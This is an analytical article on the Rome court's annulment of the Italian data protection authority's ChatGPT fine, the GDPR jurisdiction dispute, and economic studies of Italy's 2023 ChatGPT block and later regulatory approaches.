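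The Tribunale di Roma also noted that other authorities, which it did not name, had opened cases against OpenAI over the same infringements and later sent their files to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's broadly favourable analysis, calls this "the data point worth more than a thousand arguments". That overstates its weight, because an authority might hand over a difficult case for convenience even if the law did not require it. The court itself used the transfers only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached.

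Finally, the court considered three situations in which a national authority can act even though another country has the lead:

- The case concerns only an establishment in the authority's own country, or substantially affects people only there.
- The authority needs to take urgent provisional measures.
- The lead authority has decided not to handle the case.

None of the exceptions applied, because ChatGPT had users across Europe, a fine is not a provisional measure, and the court saw no sign that Ireland had declined the case.

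The court also cited two rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, which had linked the Garante's powers to the presence of a company or a stable organisation in Italy. These rulings fit the case badly, because the court accepted that the Garante had acted lawfully when it brought its charges, and OpenAI had no such presence then either.

### Complete on launch day, but four months long

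In its second ground of appeal, OpenAI argued that the five infringements were not complete, and that the case therefore belonged to Ireland even under the Garante's theory. The court rejected that theory, so it did not have to decide whether the infringements were complete. The question could matter again if a higher court preferred the Garante's theory.

OpenAI missed the deadlines of 23 March 2023 for reporting the breach and 15 May for the campaign, so those two infringements are easy to date. The finding on legal basis also fits a single date fairly well, because the Garante's complaint was that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis by the launch, and nothing OpenAI did later could change that.

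The failures on transparency and age checks are much harder to treat as complete on a single day, because people kept signing up without proper information or any age check until OpenAI closed the service. The Garante even based its transparency finding on the privacy policy of 14 March 2023, which did not exist on the day the Garante said the infringement was complete.

When it set the fine, the Garante itself treated these two infringements and the one on legal basis as having lasted four months, and said that only the block had ended them. That reasoning doesn't fit an infringement that was complete on the first day, because no block would have been needed to end it.

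The contradiction is not necessarily fatal, because the Garante described its theory in two ways. In one passage, it said that a case moves to the new lead authority only if the infringement is still going on. Under that version, the Garante could have kept these infringements by saying that they ended on 30 March 2023. But it concluded that it had jurisdiction over infringements that were both complete before 15 February 2024 and not continuing in nature. An infringement that lasted four months may fail the second condition, even if it ended long before the handover.

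The Garante had a reason to date all the infringements to launch day, but the result was unconvincing. The Garante described the same infringements inconsistently within one decision, which also supports the court's concern about uncertainty.

### A possible enforcement gap

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue that the judgment may have left no regulator competent to deal with the launch of ChatGPT. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they say the court explained how Italy lost jurisdiction but not how Ireland gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment on its territory, and they doubt that it can cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed.

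The unreported breach is the clearest example. The deadline for reporting it was 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary and almost eleven months before Ireland recognised the subsidiary. If Christakis and Monga are right, Ireland cannot punish OpenAI for failing to report the breach, and after the judgment Italy cannot either.

They also complain that the court rejected the distinction between completed and continuing infringements "without examining it". This is only partly fair. The court did not examine which infringements were complete, but it considered whether the distinction mattered and gave several reasons for rejecting it.

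Christakis and Monga illustrate the possible consequences with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. Suppose DeepSeek set up a subsidiary in one EU country and obtained recognition there a month before one of those authorities fined it. On the Rome court's reasoning, the fine would be invalid, and the other authorities would lose jurisdiction over their pending cases. If the new lead authority had no power over DeepSeek's earlier conduct, no authority could punish the company for it.

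The best reply comes from the EDPB Opinion on which the court relied. It said that a pending case continues before the new lead authority, which can use the evidence already gathered. That evidence will always concern some conduct from before the move, so the transfer would make little sense if the new authority had to ignore that conduct. ADVANT Nctm agrees that the case file "merely changes hands". But the firm says only that Ireland will "presumably" deal with the infringements, and an Italian court cannot order Ireland to do so.

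The wording of the GDPR gives Christakis and Monga some support. A lead authority has power over cross-border processing, which the regulation defines as processing in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante did not use this point. In Decision 755, it accepted that the processing was cross-border, because it could affect people in several countries.

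If the definition does exclude the launch period, though, the court was wrong to annul the fine on this ground, because Article 56 would not apply and the Garante would have kept its ordinary powers under Article 55. If the definition does not exclude it, the Irish authority is responsible for the case. Either interpretation leaves a regulator in charge as long as everyone follows it. The case would be left without a regulator only if Italian courts held that it had moved to Ireland while the Irish authority or Irish courts held that it had not. This could happen, because neither country's courts bind the other's. The Court of Justice of the EU could settle the question for both countries, and Christakis and Monga suggest that it may belong there.

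The case may also return to Italy. One of the court's three exceptions applies when the lead authority decides not to handle a case, so if the Irish authority expressly refused this one, the Garante could argue that it had regained jurisdiction. That argument would be harder to make if the Irish authority did nothing.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) presents the judgment as a guide for other companies, which could launch without an EU establishment and then create one in a convenient country before anyone issues a fine. The EDPB had foreseen something similar and told authorities to check that an establishment is real and lasting. This check would stop a company that moves only on paper, but not one that opens a genuine office at a convenient time. There is little evidence that OpenAI planned its move to escape the fine. It created the subsidiary six days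 before the block and ten months before the charges, and the court made no finding about its motives.

### The appeal and the Irish files

The Garante received the judgment on 19 March 2026 without the court's reasons and could not yet say whether it would appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. In early June, after the reasons had come out, PPC Land still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation as possible. As of December 2026, the sources consulted record no appeal. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment of 18 March.

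An appeal would matter beyond this fine. As a court of last resort, the Court of Cassation must refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice if it needs the answer to decide the case and the answer is not already clear.

The Irish authority has had some of the material for years. OpenAI reported the data breach to it in March 2023, and the authority asked for more information on 13 April and received a reply two weeks later. Decision 755 also assigned it the Garante's files on accuracy and legitimate interest. The sources consulted record no Irish decision on any of these matters, and do not show whether the Garante has since sent Ireland its files on the five infringements it had fined OpenAI for.

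## What the block and the case achieved

Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister and leader of the League party, attacked the block on Instagram on 2 April 2023, two days after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. Dubai Eye 103.8's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* quoted him calling it "disproportionate" and "hypocritical". He could not overturn the block because the Garante is independent of the government. Legal scholars and economists later took up several of his complaints.

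### The dispute over proportionality

Salvini said that many online services have privacy problems and nobody blocks them. In a longer statement, reported in Neowin's *Italian deputy Prime Minister calls ChatGPT block excessive*, he called it unacceptable that Italians had to consider using a VPN, a tool that makes a user appear to be in another country, "as happens in China". Two days later he told foreign journalists in Rome that young people, companies and start-ups used ChatGPT for work. He added that if only one of the 27 EU countries had made this choice, either the other 26 were not paying attention or Italy had overdone it, according to Futurism's *AI Italiano*.

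The claim that the Garante had singled out ChatGPT was weak, since it had issued a similar order against another chatbot, Replika, in February. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Azzollini (2023) responded to talk of a ban by noting that OpenAI itself had closed the service. That is legally correct, but it does little to show that the order was proportionate, since users lost access either way.

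Salvini's point about the other 26 countries was better. According to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023), the press reported that the French, German and Irish authorities had contacted the Garante to find out the basis for the order. The Garante had evidently not agreed a common approach with them first. Pollicino and De Gregorio, in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, also named the lack of European coordination as one of the main questions the case raised. The EDPB did not set up its task force until two weeks after the block, which was late for coordination.

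Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor who studied the block's effect on share prices, objected that the Garante acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials", and said that regulation should rest on cost-benefit analysis (quoted in Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*). Consulting politicians about a single case would be hard to reconcile with the Garante's independence, but that objection doesn't apply to consulting OpenAI. Under the GDPR's preamble, authorities should hear those affected before taking measures against them. The Garante sent its first questions on 4 April, when ChatGPT was already closed.

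*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* criticizes the block on different grounds, calling it a "flawed regulatory endeavour" because the regulator failed to take account of how generative AI differs from other technology. This criticism applies to the demand that OpenAI correct false statements about people, which OpenAI could not technically do. It applies less well to the other demands, since a regulator doesn't need to understand language models to ask for a privacy notice or an age check.

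Tech Newsday's *OpenAI to address privacy concerns raised by Italian Data Protection Agency* (2023) reported the Garante's reply that it had no intention of putting a brake on AI development. On 11 April the Garante replaced the open-ended block with a list of conditions. It could have started with that list and a deadline, and it never explained in detail why questioning OpenAI for a few weeks first would have been too slow. New users, some of them children, were signing up every day, but most of the Garante's complaints concerned practices that were already months old.

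The best argument for the block is that OpenAI quickly changed its practices in response. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened ordinary investigations that spring. But by March 2026 none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, Theodore Christakis wrote for the Cross-Border Data Forum.

### Programmers without ChatGPT

The block let economists compare people in Italy, who lost ChatGPT overnight, with people in neighbouring countries who kept it. Several used GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, because it records the time of every public action.

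*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was the first study of the block, and it appeared while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy. It compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

That figure is based on one measure, whether a user published a release (a version of a program ready for others to download). Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% normally did this on a given day, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. A release usually comes at the end of a longer piece of work, so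 the block may have only delayed some releases until later in the week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block. On Monday 3 April, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's index, which measures relative interest, not the number of people searching. Over the week, use of Tor bridges rose by about 9%. These bridges are hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location. This is good evidence that people tried to get around the block, but the data cannot show whether they were the programmers who published fewer releases.

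The same economists replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison group. It compared the four working days starting 27 March with the four starting 3 April. The large fall disappeared, and the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output across all Italian users, although they closed slightly fewer issues, the entries that programmers use to track bugs and tasks.

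Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users' output did not change significantly, but they closed fewer issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have given beginners code with errors they could not easily spot or fix, but acknowledge that it may just have distracted beginners.

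A larger study reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Italian users' combined total of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code fell by 6.4% during the block. Most of this drop came from the quarter of users with the newest accounts, whose total fell by 15.2%, while the others showed no significant change.

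| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the block began | Two business days, then three more | Four working days | The four-week block and four weeks after |
| Overall effect | Releases down about 50% for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% during the block |
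| Less experienced users | Mixed | Output up | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short to capture how software projects work. The short window doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone, which includes the four days in which the 2024 paper found no overall change. The studies also define beginners differently, use different comparison countries and measure output differently. They don't yet establish whether beginners gained or lost from the block.

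Two further results in *Beyond Code* are tentative. Users took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, but the drop is only weakly significant. Their reviews and discussions of other people's code did not fall during the block, but rose 9.6% above the earlier level after ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues think the tool had freed up time for this work, but the rise is significant on its own in only one of the four weeks.

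The studies also disagree about which other tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard stayed accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. By those dates, neither was officially open to Italians in April 2023. GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code, kept working. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. The gap is consistent with some people switching to Copilot, but it is too small to distinguish from chance.

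Copilot and VPNs remained available during the block, so these papers measured the effect of making one new tool harder to reach. A company that expects ChatGPT back within weeks has no reason to reorganise its work or retrain its staff, so a four-week block is weak evidence of how much harm a permanent one would do.

### Share prices, analysts and hotel reviews

The largest estimate of economic harm comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in the United Kingdom. It counted a company as exposed if it worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT can help with many tasks. Shares in exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse during the block than the comparison implied. The effect was stronger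 for small and young companies.

About half of the 9% gap comes from other countries, where exposed companies beat less exposed ones by 4.7% over the period. In Italy they trailed by about 4%. The 9% is also a very large loss for a block that most people expected to be short, and exposed Italian companies did not regain it in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future regulation. Something else that affected only Italian technology shares would produce the same pattern, though the team found no such drop when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022.

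The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. The full title of Savat's article, published by Bertomeu's university, says the ban hurt Italy's economy, which goes further than the results of Bertomeu's team.

The evidence on financial analysts is more direct, because it compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company. A later version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. Its abstract reports that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block, issued fewer earnings forecasts and made less accurate ones. The abstract gives no estimate for share prices.

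*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France, and found that ChatGPT's availability increased the number of reviews written on desktop computers. It is debatable whether losing some of these reviews during the block did any harm, since a chatbot may have written part of the text.

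Together, the studies suggest that the block caused mostly modest disruption to people who already relied on ChatGPT. None of them measures the value of better privacy information or of keeping young children off the service, so they cover only one side of the cost-benefit analysis that Bertomeu wanted.

### What changed at OpenAI

Christakis has doubts about the Rome judgment, but he thinks the block achieved more than the fine did. Writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum the day after the annulment, he said that OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks because "a regulator forced the issue". He also said that the wider European investigations had helped push OpenAI and other AI companies to establish themselves in Europe, and that none of this would have happened voluntarily.

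He is right about the speed but gives the Garante too much credit for some of the changes. OpenAI's privacy policy, its online opt-out form and its Irish subsidiary all existed before the block, and age verification came only in the autumn. The investigations may still have affected what the subsidiary later did.

On 25 April 2023, OpenAI also let ChatGPT users turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. Mira Murati told Reuters that the feature came from months of work and not from the Italian block. She had an obvious reason to say so, but OpenAI could hardly have built it from nothing in two weeks.

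The Garante's influence is clearest where OpenAI did something for the first time soon after the Garante ordered it to. In the best examples, OpenAI introduced a notice and objection form for people who had never used ChatGPT, and stopped relying on contract as its legal basis for training on users' chats.

OpenAI had opened its forms to all of Europe, and VelvetMag (2023) reports that it offered some of its measures outside Europe too. The Garante had no power to require either. OpenAI probably found one form for Europe easier to run than one just for Italy, and it knew that other regulators were asking questions.

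The Yoti age checks stayed in Italy, at least in the version OpenAI described in November 2023. OpenAI was still relying on its new legal basis, legitimate interest, when the Garante adopted the fine a year later. But this basis suited OpenAI best, and no regulator has ruled on whether it was valid.

### Christakis's doubts about the fine

The fine added little to these changes. OpenAI had made them before the Garante fined it, and the Rome court suspended the second information campaign before annulling the fine. Christakis thought the findings of non-compliance were hard to contest, but he questioned the size of the fine from the start. In his article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, he compares the €15 million fine with the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company widely criticised for mass surveillance.

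The comparison makes OpenAI's fine look heavy because it ignores the size of the companies. The legal maximum is €20 million for a business with turnover below €500 million, such as Clearview, while OpenAI's fine was well below the maximum that applied to it. The large share of the fine that the Garante assigned to the information campaign is a better reason to doubt the amount.

### Other chatbots, other methods

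European regulators have since tried several ways of influencing AI companies.

| Service | Regulator | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Garante | Provisional limitation in February 2023, fine of €5 million in 2025 | Its maker added age checks, which the Garante still found deficient in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Garante | Limitation order in January 2025 | The block was still in force in March 2026 |
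| Meta's AI models | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Negotiation from spring 2024 | Meta paused training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year |
| Grok, the chatbot on X | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Urgent application to the Irish High Court in August 2024 | X agreed to stop using the disputed European posts permanently |

The Garante used much the same method against DeepSeek as against OpenAI, but the outcome was very different. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and negotiated, while DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Blocking a company that takes this position keeps it out of the market, at least officially, but gives the regulator no influence over how the company trains its models.

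Ireland could obtain its results without taking a service away from anyone because the disputes concerned the use of posts for training, and Facebook, Instagram and X could run without that training. Meta had also not yet started the disputed training, whereas OpenAI had finished training its models before the Garante stepped in. Meta went ahead with it in May 2025, with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards such as removing identifying details. As the lead authority for Meta and X, Ireland could also seek changes for the whole EU, which Italy could not do with OpenAI.

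Christakis describes the OpenAI fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the period when generative AI reached the public. This is correct for ChatGPT but too broad for generative AI as a whole, because the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind Replika. That fine concerned the service as it stood on 2 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante found no valid legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks, much the same failings it alleged against OpenAI. Although Replika had been available since 2017, the fine concerned a generative chatbot during the period Christakis describes.

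### One supervisor for AI models

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, makes the European Commission the sole supervisor of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Their providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

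A company cannot change its supervisor under these rules by opening an office in Dublin, so the argument on which the Garante lost in Rome would not arise. But the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place and covers few of the Garante's complaints. The training summary comes closest to the information the Garante wanted, but it describes sources in general terms and gives nobody a right to object. National data protection authorities still decide whether a company had a legal basis to train on personal data, whether its chatbot's statements about people are accurate enough, and whether it reported a leak to the right regulator.
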